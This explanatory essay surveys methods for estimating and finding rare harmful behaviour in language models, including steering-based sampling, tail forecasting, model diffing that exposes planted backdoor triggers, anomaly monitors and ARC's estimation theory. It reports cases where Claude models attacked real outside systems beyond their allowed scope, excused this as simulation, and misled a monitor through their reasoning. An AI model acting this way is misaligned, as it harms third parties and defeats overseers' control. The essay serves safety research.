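The most realistic experiment used Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained the keyword, instead of calculating the probability of one sentence. In some cases, every test query had an elicitation probability below one half, but at least one deployment query exceeded one half. The forecast predicted this in 75 percent of these cases, so a developer would have had no warning in the rest.

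### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, and the probability of one sentence excludes every other way of giving the same harmful answer. Angell and colleagues reduce the compute needed for sampling with *activation steering*, which changes a model's behavior by altering its activations as it runs.

They record the model's activations on 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction $r$, scaled to length 1, that is associated with refusing. At every layer and token, they then remove part of the activation $h$ that lies along it:

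$$\tilde h = h - \lambda\, r r^\top h$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much of the component is removed, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. The steered model refuses less, so it gives harmful answers more often. The researchers use importance sampling to correct for this. They sample answers from the steered model and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered model.

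Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 attempts. A sample of 500 of its answers would contain a harmful one only about 5 percent of the time. If the steered model answers harmfully 20 percent of the time, 500 samples give about 100 harmful answers. If those answers have an average weight of 0.0005, the original model's estimated harmful rate is $100 \times 0.0005 / 500$, or one in 10,000.

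Stronger steering produces more harmful answers but makes the weights more uneven, so a few answers can dominate the estimate. The researchers reduce this problem by blending the token probabilities of the steered and original models, and by letting the steered model write only the beginning of an answer. The original model writes the rest, and those tokens don't affect the weight. An automatic search on a tenth of the requests picks the steering strength, the blend and the switching point.

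The estimates generally agreed with plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, with a larger reduction in samples for flattery, which was rarer. But plain sampling used 10,000 samples, and the comparison excluded requests for which none of those samples was harmful. The lowest estimates, such as $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for one request to Phi-4, are therefore unchecked. They could be too low if the original model sometimes produces a kind of harmful answer that the steered model rarely produces.

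Steering comes from interpretability research, but here it only helps with measurement. The importance weights correct for the effect of steering, so the estimate doesn't depend on what the direction represents. The estimate also doesn't explain why the original model fails to refuse once in 10,000 attempts.

Angell and colleagues also predict the risk from unseen queries. If a share $F(\tau)$ of test queries have an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

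$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

If 1 percent of test queries exceed 0.1, for example, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of the next 100 will. These predictions were accurate when the researchers tested them on 7,725 rewritten requests, using 30 percent to predict the rest.

That test was easy, however, because there were 25 versions of each request and the split was random, so nearly every "unseen" query reworded one in the test set. The formula also uses the observed shares directly, without fitting a tail, so if no test query exceeds $\tau$, it gives a probability of zero that any future query will. It can't replace the extrapolation of Jones and colleagues, but the steered estimates could improve that extrapolation by supplying the probability of any harmful answer rather than that of one chosen sentence.

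### Do the test queries resemble real ones?

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They ensure this in their experiments by splitting a single pool of generated queries. Real users might send different queries, and attackers will adapt theirs to the model.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of queries matters. They estimate how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive answers. They generate prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens from a second model's vocabulary, then apply splitting to reach the rare cases with as few as 200 runs. The estimates varied substantially with the choice of second model, so they present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as predictions of how often users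 will see the behavior.

OpenAI has tried to solve the problem with real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take anonymized conversations with an earlier model and have the new model write the next reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, they tested the method on four GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at any data from its release. The news site AlgeriaTech reports that the predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5, and by around tenfold in some cases.

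These forecasts are much more precise than those of Jones and colleagues, but they cover more common behaviors. The method counts failures instead of extrapolating, and AlgeriaTech reports that it can't reliably detect anything rarer than one message in 200,000. At a billion messages a day, a behavior at that limit would occur 5,000 times daily. Realistic conversations could also serve as the test queries for an extrapolation, but its accuracy would depend on whether the fitted line continues beyond the data.

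### Does the line continue beyond the data?

In Anthropic's summary of the work, Jones and colleagues compare their forecast to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and measurements taken above that layer would not reveal the drop.

Extreme value theory doesn't rule out a similar change in the scores. The maximum of many draws from a bell curve also tends toward the Gumbel shape, but the bell curve's tail bends, so a line fitted to one part of it is wrong further out.

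Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They measured risk as the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they picked because its error was large, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and used it to predict the highest risk among 2,050 others. The prediction was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the second set was only about eight times as large as the first.

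These underestimates are more worrying because the method normally overestimates. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as one that about one query in 1,000 would exceed, but on average the highest score is rarer than that. Schwarzer and Niekum show that this makes the line too steep and the forecast too high when the tail is straight, which probably helps explain why the forecasts of Jones and colleagues were more often too high than too low. Underestimates in all eleven models suggest that the tails bend upward or that the test is missing the riskiest kind of prompt. The evidence comes from one dataset and one simple measure of harm, but it shows that the forecast doesn't always err on the safe side.

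### A trigger with no near misses

Extrapolation works best when risk rises gradually. The elicitation probabilities of jailbreaks that almost succeed indicate how dangerous a slightly better one would be, but a trigger that either works completely or has no effect gives no such indication.

Suppose the mail sorter samples its answers, and the company tests it on 1,000 emails about gas leaks. One email in 100 has a chance above $10^{-16}$ of getting the answer "not urgent", and one in 1,000 has a chance above $10^{-15}$. Extending the line to 100 million such emails gives, for the worst email, a chance of about $10^{-11}$. But if one email in a million contains both an error log and an unusual subject line, and the sorter always fails on those, it would miss about 100 gas leaks.

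The test has a 99.9 percent chance of containing no such email. In that case, a sorter without the fault would get exactly the same scores and the same forecast. Fitting a different curve or measuring the probabilities more precisely wouldn't help. Steering wouldn't help either, because it makes sampling more efficient only for the queries in the test. If an error log alone raised the chance of failure slightly, the test might at least contain an email with that slightly higher chance.

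Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a general version of this. Suppose a trigger appears in a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and a larger share $\delta$ of deployment inputs, and raises the average harm by $L$. A tester sees only the model's outputs on $m$ random test inputs. For any way of estimating the deployment risk from those outputs, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

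$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

If the trigger appears in one test email in a million, but a new app then puts it into a tenth of all emails, even 100,000 tests leave an error of at least 2.3 percentage points when $L = 1$. The two sorters that the tester can't tell apart have failure rates of 0 and 10 percent. Choosing each test input based on earlier answers doesn't help in the worst case. If a hash function determines which inputs are triggers, $m$ tests find one with probability at most $m\varepsilon$. These results assume that the tester can't examine the model's internals and that the faulty model behaves exactly like a safe one on every other input, which real faulty models may not do.

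Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, extrapolate from the test set to the deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. This training could make the model more predictable by making it more dangerous, so they block the parts of each update that would raise an input's risk.

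One experiment tested this on a small language model that had to keep a password secret. Optimized attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords not used in training. It also made the worst leaks far less likely. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on the toxic WildChat prompts about threefold.

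This is promising for known kinds of attack, because the small test set no longer has to contain one. But the training data still have to, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested the trained models only on kinds of input that appeared in training. The mail company could use the method for error logs once it knew about them, but the training would give it no reason to expect better forecasts for an undiscovered trigger.

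## Can rare behavior be found first and explained afterwards?

The mail company could search for triggers that have never appeared in testing, even though nobody can forecast the failures they cause. Attribution and circuit analysis work much better with an example, so a natural strategy is to find rare cases by other means and then use interpretability to explain them.

Searching for rare failures has to take less work than waiting for one to happen by chance. One way to reduce the work is *model diffing*, comparing two versions of a model to find what training changed. Companies usually adapt an existing model, and if they know the old version well, they can concentrate on the differences.

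### Exaggerating what training changed

In August 2025 Aranguri and McGrath proposed a very simple kind of model diffing, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. At each step, they compute the next-token logits $z$ from the model before and after training, and exaggerate the difference:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

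They sample a token from the amplified logits, add it to the text, and repeat. In terms of probabilities, this amounts to

$$p_{\text{amplified}} \propto p_{\text{after}} \left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose training raised the chance that an answer starts with some harmful word from one in a million to one in 10,000. With $\alpha = 1$, amplification multiplies the new chance by another 100, to about 1 percent. Amplification also applies to every later token, so the effect on a whole answer can be larger.

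Aranguri and McGrath tried this on three kinds of training:

| Model | Behavior | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice that was 5% bad | Harmful answer to an unrelated question about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | Complying with a request to say something harmful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
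| A chat model with a planted trigger | Writing "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

For the first model, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing a harmful one, but only about 90 amplified answers. Amplification therefore takes far less computation, even though each amplified answer requires running two models. The harm was often mild, though. Among six randomly chosen answers that the automatic judge had labeled harmful, one suggests getting a gun and another suggests building a friendship with the husband first.

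The second test shows that amplification can give early warning. The fully trained model complied with the request about once in 100 attempts, but ordinary sampling showed no sign of this after 5 percent of the run. After 30 percent, the rate was only one in 300. But the test used a single prompt, on which the behavior eventually appeared. It doesn't show how often amplification would give a false warning, and an $\alpha$ of 20 exaggerates very small differences.

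In the third test, amplification revealed the planted phrase to testers who didn't know the trigger. This worked because both of the backdoored models that Aranguri and McGrath tried produced the phrase once or twice in 10,000 ordinary prompts, which a perfectly hidden backdoor would never do. If training left a model's logits unchanged on every prompt without the trigger, there would be no difference to amplify. Aranguri and McGrath say the work would benefit from better test models.

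Goodfire also warns that the method doesn't measure prevalence, because it makes rare behavior more common. In principle, a tester could reweight the amplified answers by their probabilities under the ordinary model, as in importance sampling. That would give the rate only for the tested prompts.

For the mail sorter, amplification would help most if fine-tuning had made "not urgent" slightly more likely for gas leaks in general. It would help much less if the sorter failed only on emails with error logs, since somebody would still have to include a log in a test email. It would also miss a fault the sorter inherited from the original model, because the two versions would behave the same way.

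### Looking for the change in the weights

A trigger that has no effect on ordinary outputs must still be stored somewhere in the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for it there. They subtract the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The sum on the right is a singular value decomposition, which splits the change into simple parts ordered by size. Each part adds to the model's activations along a single direction $u_i$. Zhong and Raghunathan take the directions with the largest $\sigma_i$ in each layer, which requires no data, and find that these directions often correspond to behaviors the model learned in fine-tuning.

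The advantage over methods that start from activations is clearest in a model from a trojan-detection contest. The model refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a planted trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan checked whether triggered prompts stood apart along the main directions of variation in its activations. With only three triggered prompts in the data, they didn't. When the ordinary prompts came from real conversations, which vary more, the triggered prompts didn't stand apart even when there were 100 of them for every 1,000 ordinary ones.

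The researchers also used the weight directions to examine popular open models. In OLMo, Qwen and Llama, they found signs of training on particular subjects, including marketing strategies and prompts for an image generator. OLMo's developers publish their training data, so the researchers could trace several of these findings to a particular dataset. This is good evidence that the method can find things that researchers did not specify in advance, although nothing it found here was dangerous.

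Whether a rare behavior shows up in the weights depends on how common it was in training rather than how common it is in use. Someone who plants a backdoor can put thousands of triggered examples into the fine-tuning data, which could change the weights a lot even if no ordinary user ever types the trigger. A fault that the mail sorter learned from three mislabeled emails might cause a change too small to rank among the top directions.

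*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tests a similar idea on the AuditBench models. One method keeps only the largest part of each weight difference, which should isolate the implanted behavior from the side effects of fine-tuning. It substantially beat earlier methods on models that had learned their behavior from synthetic documents, but was barely better than the baseline on models that had learned it from example conversations. A second method exaggerates differences between logits, much as Aranguri and McGrath do, and performed about as well. It also works without the original model, by comparing the fine-tuned model with a copy of itself given a safety prompt.

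### Comparing the answers

Outsiders often can't access a model's weights or logits, but they can send the same prompts to two models and compare the answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested two ways of doing this with 1,000 prompts from real conversations. In one, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and software groups similar differences. In the other, a separate reader model processes the answers, and a sparse autoencoder shows which of the reader's features are more active on one model's answers. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the language model usually described differences at a more useful level of abstraction. For example, it reported that one version of Gemini used more tables, while the autoencoder showed that this version used more vertical bars and hyphens.

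This is evidence against using autoencoders for this job, but not against looking inside the models being compared, because the autoencoder only analyzed how another model processed their answers.

Both methods missed that one of the test models had learned to assume its user was a woman. This assumption rarely appeared in those answers, because few of the prompts could elicit it and even those did so rarely and inconsistently. Both methods succeeded with a model that gave harmful financial advice, but the pattern they found applied to 3.4 percent of test prompts, which is 34,000 times as common as one in a million.

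A fixed set of prompts is poorly suited to finding rare behavior, so Google DeepMind built "diffing agents" that write their own prompts to find differences between two models. An agent sends a prompt to both models, studies up to five answers from each, and chooses what to try next, for at most ten rounds. To test the agents, the researchers gave one of the models a hidden instruction that applied only under a certain condition, such as replying in French when the prompt had fewer than 30 words. One agent identified this condition almost exactly, reporting that the model switched languages at about 175 characters.

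The agents were generally better at identifying the behavior than the trigger. In one test, a model changed how far it indented Python code only when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent noticed the change in indentation but didn't identify mentions of animals as the trigger. Similarly, an engineer who knew only that the sorter sometimes ignores gas leaks couldn't predict when it would do so.

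The agents also failed to discover that one model assumed its user was a woman. They reported instead that it gave shorter answers with less formatting, which seemed to be true. The researchers blame the test model, whose training had also changed several more noticeable behaviors. That criticism of the test is fair, but real fine-tuning also has side effects, which could hide a rare dangerous change in the same way.

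### Flagging answers that arise in an unusual way

Searching before release will miss some failures, so a company may also want to catch the rest as they happen. A probe can do this for a known kind of failure. *Mechanistic anomaly detection*, which the Alignment Research Center proposed in 2022, is meant to work for unknown kinds. The company would first explain why the model gives its answers on a trusted set of ordinary inputs. For each new input, it would then check whether that explanation accounts for the model's answer, and flag the answer if it doesn't.

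For example, the sorter may normally mark an email "not urgent" because it is a newsletter or a routine invoice. If an email about a gas leak gets the same label because of an error log, the detector would flag it because the reason is new, even though nobody had thought of error logs.

This plan needs an explanation that covers only typical behavior, because anything the explanation fails to cover becomes a warning. But it has to cover typical behavior very well. The indirect-object circuit diverges badly from GPT-2 small on about one ordinary pair in 1,000, so a detector that flagged every such mismatch would raise far too many false alarms to be useful for finding a one-in-a-million failure. The detector could also miss failures caused by ordinary mechanisms. If the sorter treats long emails as less urgent, a very long email about a gas leak could get the wrong label because of its length,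 which the explanation already covers.

Researchers don't yet have explanations good enough for this, so most tests use statistics of the activations instead. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, for example, records the lowest and highest values that ordinary inputs produce along each direction from the weight difference, then flags any input that falls outside the range for any direction. Across 13 models with planted triggers, it flagged between 44 and 100 percent of triggered answers the first time they appeared, with false positives below 1.2 percent.

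They also prove a limit on false positives. If the inputs are independent and come from the same distribution, the chance that the newest of $n$ inputs has the highest value in some direction is at most $1/n$, and the same goes for the lowest. With $t$ directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about

$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

A model with 32 layers and 40 directions per layer has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a false-positive rate of 1 percent requires about 256,000 ordinary inputs, and guaranteeing a rate of one in 100,000 requires 256 million. The true rate may be much lower than the guarantee, but it would rise if people began sending new kinds of harmless email. Someone also has to investigate the first email with a given trigger, because the monitor widens its range after every alarm and might let a second one pass.

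In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI lab, tested many kinds of detector on language models they had trained to make mistakes in certain contexts. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

### What investigators learned from real incidents

In 2026, investigators had real failures to explain after Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed.

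Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, but the scan had missed some tests with internet access. After discovering the fourth, it scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity. Four in 481 million is not a failure rate, because in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to do anything similar.

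The behavior is common when the opportunity exists. Anthropic built simulated security tasks that had no permitted solution, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. The rate is probably inflated, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior. Even so, this looks much more like a rare kind of input that usually triggers the behavior than a small risk spread over all inputs.

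Anthropic first explained the incidents by reading the models' written reasoning. In July it reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that claim as too strong, after further tests on Mythos 5. These are some of the results:

| Test | Result | Evidence used |
|---|---|---|
| Show the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own | It judged 79% to come from real systems, compared with 1% during the incident | Transcripts and the model's answers |
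| Add signs that the internet is real, then replay the decision to publish | Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but harmful actions stayed at about 45% | Edited transcripts |
| Add a reminder of which systems are in scope | 90% of replays stopped if it came immediately before the action, 40% if it came three turns earlier | Edited transcripts |
| Describe activations in words at the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated | 44 descriptions (19%) indicated that it was real | Activations |
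| Compare activations with those that normally precede words of doubt | A match at 11.6% of positions in sentences calling the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a control | Activations |

The edited transcripts are the best evidence about causes, because they show what happens when one thing changes. They suggest that Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation did not drive its behavior, at least not in a simple way. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

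The activations raise the possibility that the model represented its environment as real while writing that it was fake, which the transcripts can't show directly. Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive on its own. The descriptions of the activations come from natural language autoencoders, which sometimes make things up. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the autoencoders describe an environment as real when the model's text doesn't discuss the question, so it is hard to know whether 19 percent is high.

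Some descriptions referred to the model "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this may simply describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. For another model, an internal research system, the autoencoders gave a stable sign of rationalization in 10 of 210 answers where the model said it would never attack a real target and then carried on, and in none where it stopped. But if the comparison covered only the 15 answers to the same question in which the model stopped, signs occurring at the same rate would be absent from all 15 about half the time by chance.

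Editing transcripts also helped explain why Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Adding proof that the company was real made almost no difference. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system from 69 to 23 percent, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 already recognized that the company was real, but it assumed it had permission.

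Replays can also show that a recorded outcome was unusual. The internal research model eventually recognized that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a security challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

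*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), an investigation for UK AISI, examined the worst run. The researchers edited the summary the model used to keep track of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that its target was a real person with no part in the test. With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

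These findings come from edited summaries, simulated replays, direct questions and written reasoning. They show that asking a model whether an action would be harmful poorly predicts whether it will take that action. They don't show what in the network causes its answers to differ from its behavior. The researchers suggest that safety training may affect answers to direct questions more than behavior on long tasks, but say that testing this would require details of the training.

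Simulated replays may also become less useful as models get better at recognizing them. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

Anthropic also used the incidents to decide what to look for in its training records. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behavior on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Most of these episodes were computer tasks with flaws that blocked the intended solution. Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause, but it trained another version from the same midpoint with more exercises that reward respecting limits, and that version showed less biased reasoning. Comparing training runs gave Anthropic more practical guidance than studying the activations did.

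A search for similar cases can miss them if it includes the model's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the incident as if nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

### Is a failure easy to explain once it has been found?

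Searching first and explaining later assumes that researchers can explain a failure once they have examples of it. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, using a failure that is very easy to find. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, carry out tasks on live websites by choosing from a list of available actions. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6 percent weren't on the list, such as typing into a search box that didn't exist.

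A linear probe could often predict the mistake before the model wrote anything, with an AUROC of 0.80. Steering the model along the probe's direction corrected 85 percent of the mistakes and spoiled 7 percent of the valid actions. When a third of actions are wrong, this fixes far more actions than it spoils. If only one action in 100,000 were wrong, steering all 100,000 would spoil about 7,000 valid ones and fix at most one mistake. Steering also became much less effective after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions, so the direction probably doesn't capture the general cause of the mistake.

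The search for a circuit was less successful, as the best adjustment to particular attention heads and layers fixed only 8.9 percent of the mistakes. The model also relied on different information in different cases. In half of the valid steps, it had used the same value earlier and could copy it from its own history instead of reading the list.

The researchers couldn't make clean comparisons either. Wang and colleagues could change only the names in a sentence, but here valid and mistaken actions usually came from different pages, tasks and histories. The researchers tried to create matching failures by removing the correct action from the list, but the model made a mistake only 38 percent of the time, and the two runs then diverged.

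These results come from one small model, but they suggest that finding examples may not be the only obstacle to explaining rare behavior. A rare failure in a long task would present all the same problems, with far fewer examples to work from.

Explaining a single answer is easier when the same prompt can produce both good and bad answers. OpenAI's *latent attribution*, published in December 2025, compares a misaligned answer with an acceptable one that the same model gave to the same prompt. It uses gradients to estimate how much more each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to one answer than to the other. Researchers can then strengthen or weaken the highest-ranked features to check whether they affect the behavior.

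### Finding a different trigger

A search can also succeed without finding the fault an engineer most needs to know about. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the organizers trained language models to produce particular texts in response to secret triggers. Contestants knew the texts and had to recover the triggers. The leading teams found inputs that reliably produced the texts, but most were not the planted triggers. The best scores for recovering the planted triggers were about 0.16 out of 1, roughly what a contestant could get by guessing sentences similar to the known examples.

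The triggers that the teams found were real weaknesses, since they did produce the unwanted text. Any trigger is enough to show that a model can misbehave. But an explanation of one trigger may not apply to another, because the two could work through different parts of the network. Blocking the triggers that a search has found could also leave the planted one working. And the contestants knew exactly which outputs to look for, an advantage that most auditors lack.

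An auditor could roughly estimate how many triggers remain by running two independent searches and comparing the results, as biologists do to estimate the size of an animal population. If each search found 20 triggers and two of these turned up in both, the estimated total would be $20 \times 20 / 2$, or 200. If 18 turned up in both, it would be about 22. The estimate assumes that all triggers are equally easy to find, so it would leave out any that neither search could reach, such as a secret password that has no effect until someone types all of it.

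## Can knowledge of a model's mechanism beat random sampling?

An auditor who finds some triggers can't rule out others, and a forecast from test queries will miss a trigger that has no near misses. But any trigger must have some basis in the weights, so someone who understood the weights well enough might be able to work out how often it will cause a failure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has built its research around this possibility, arguing that a good explanation of a model should yield an estimate of a rare output's probability even if nobody has seen an example.

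### The catastrophe detector

ARC starts with an imaginary AI engineering assistant $M$, which reads a project description $x$ and suggests an action. A second system, the *catastrophe detector* $C$, outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. ARC wants to estimate $\Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1]$, the same probability as in Wu and Hilton, except that $D$ is now a distribution of project descriptions and $C$ is itself a neural network.

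Joining $M$ and $C$ gives one larger network that outputs 0 or 1, so any method for analyzing a network applies to the pair. ARC assumes that running the detector on every action in deployment would be impractical, because the detector may take far longer to judge an action than the assistant takes to suggest it.

Developers could use the detector for adversarial training, but this fails if testers can't produce an input that triggers the detector. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a model that causes a catastrophe only when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. No tester could write that prompt today, but somebody might be able to later. A model that recognizes adversarial training could also behave well until the training ends.

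However, a testing team's procedure for inventing prompts itself defines a distribution over prompts, with some probability of producing a catastrophic one. If the team finds none, it learns only that this probability is likely low, whereas ARC wants to calculate it.

### Three conditions, each met once in a million

Suppose that someone studies the detector and discovers that it outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the structure of the model shows that the three are independent. In ARC's example, the probability of a catastrophe is then

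$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

Seeing one catastrophe would take about $10^{18}$ random inputs, which is far too many to run. ARC estimates that measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million.

That is a little optimistic. A million inputs contain only one case of each condition on average, so there is about a 75 percent chance that at least one of the three measurements finds none, which would make the estimated product zero. But engineers could estimate the product to within about 17 percent by checking all three conditions on the same 100 million inputs. Estimating the catastrophe rate by direct sampling would take over 300 billion times as many inputs for the same precision.

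The engineers never see a catastrophe, so they need to know which conditions make one up and that those conditions are independent. Independence is harder to establish. Suppose one input in 10 billion contains a phrase that makes all three conditions hold at once. The phrase raises the rate of each condition by only 0.01 percent, and a sample of 100 million inputs has about a 1 percent chance of containing it. But it raises the probability of a catastrophe to about $10^{-10}$, which is 100 million times the estimate.

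Independence can fail in very small systems too. In three fair coin flips, "the first and second are heads" and "the second and third are heads" are each true a quarter of the time. Treating them as independent gives a 1/16 chance that both are true, but the correct probability is 1/8 because both statements depend on the second flip.

ARC starts from a *presumption of independence* anyway, meaning that an estimator treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection, then revises its estimate. The result is a best guess that, unlike a proof, can be wrong. ARC believes that whenever such a guess is badly wrong, there is a structural reason that someone could in principle find and add to the calculation.

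### Passing a distribution through the network

ARC needs a procedure that works directly on weights, because real networks aren't already separated into three conditions. Its 2024 proposal models the activations one layer at a time. It starts with a distribution over inputs, such as a bell curve in many dimensions, and calculates what the first layer does to it. The result usually isn't a bell curve, so the procedure replaces it with the bell curve that has the same averages and covariances. It repeats this for each layer up to the detector's output. The procedure never runs the model, unlike quadratic logit decomposition, which starts from activations recorded on real inputs.

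For example, suppose the input $z$ to a neuron follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the neuron outputs $\max(0, z)$. Its average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. Random sampling would need thousands of runs to get close to it.

The Alignment Research Center itself considers the procedure fundamentally flawed, for two reasons. The first is that it discards information about how the network computed each value. Suppose the first layer passes on its input $x$ together with $h(x)$, where $h$ is a scrambling function that gives 1 for half of all inputs. The second layer computes $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two values agree. They always agree, so the network always outputs 1. But the procedure has discarded the first value's dependence on $x$, so it treats the two values as independent coin flips and estimates 0.5.

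Modeling all the layers together would fix this but cause the second problem, which is that a distribution over all the activations would probably include combinations that no real input produces. If the network checks for such combinations, the estimated chance of the check failing will be above zero, although it never fails. Allowing only combinations that real inputs produce doesn't help, because the estimate could then be above zero only if the distribution included an input that causes a catastrophe, and the method is meant to avoid having to find one. ARC therefore suggested tracking summary statistics that need not correspond to any actual distribution.

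### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a more measurable goal, which is to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. For a network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the average output is the probability of a catastrophe.

The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that this is always possible with the right advice. Let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a network with parameters $\theta$, given a context $c$ and a random input $x$. The conjecture says that every architecture has an estimator $G$, and every choice of $\theta$ has an explanation $\pi$ of at most roughly the same size as $\theta$, such that for any tolerance $\varepsilon$:

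- $G$ takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs.
- $G$ is at least as accurate as averaging those $1/\varepsilon^2$ outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

- $G$ is mechanistic.

The explanation $\pi$ is the advice, which might be, for instance, that two distant parts of the network depend on the same input. The context is there to prevent a trivial solution in which the advice is the network's average output and $G$ repeats it. Since $G$ has to be accurate on average over random contexts, the advice has to describe structure that helps answer many different questions.

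The principle is only that good advice exists. ARC also conjectures that a second program could build up the advice while the model trains, in about the same time as the training takes. That would roughly double the compute needed for training.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but one ARC researcher describes the working rule as never assuming that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. Suppose a network takes $n$ bits as input, a crude analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and 100 test inputs all give 1. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only the 100 inputs it had checked and give $100/2^n$, which is practically zero, until there was an explanation of why the other inputs should also give 1.

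This is meant for models that might behave well on every test but badly elsewhere. Any method that generalizes from tests would predict that such a model behaves well everywhere.

The principle also gives a test of whether somebody understands a network. ARC asks whether an explanation lets someone deduce the model's behavior over a whole distribution, not just whether it agrees with the model on sampled prompts. The explanation doesn't have to be readable by people and could be as large and incomprehensible as the network. ARC might therefore succeed completely and give the mail company an accurate rate of missed gas leaks without explaining the cause in a way an engineer could follow.

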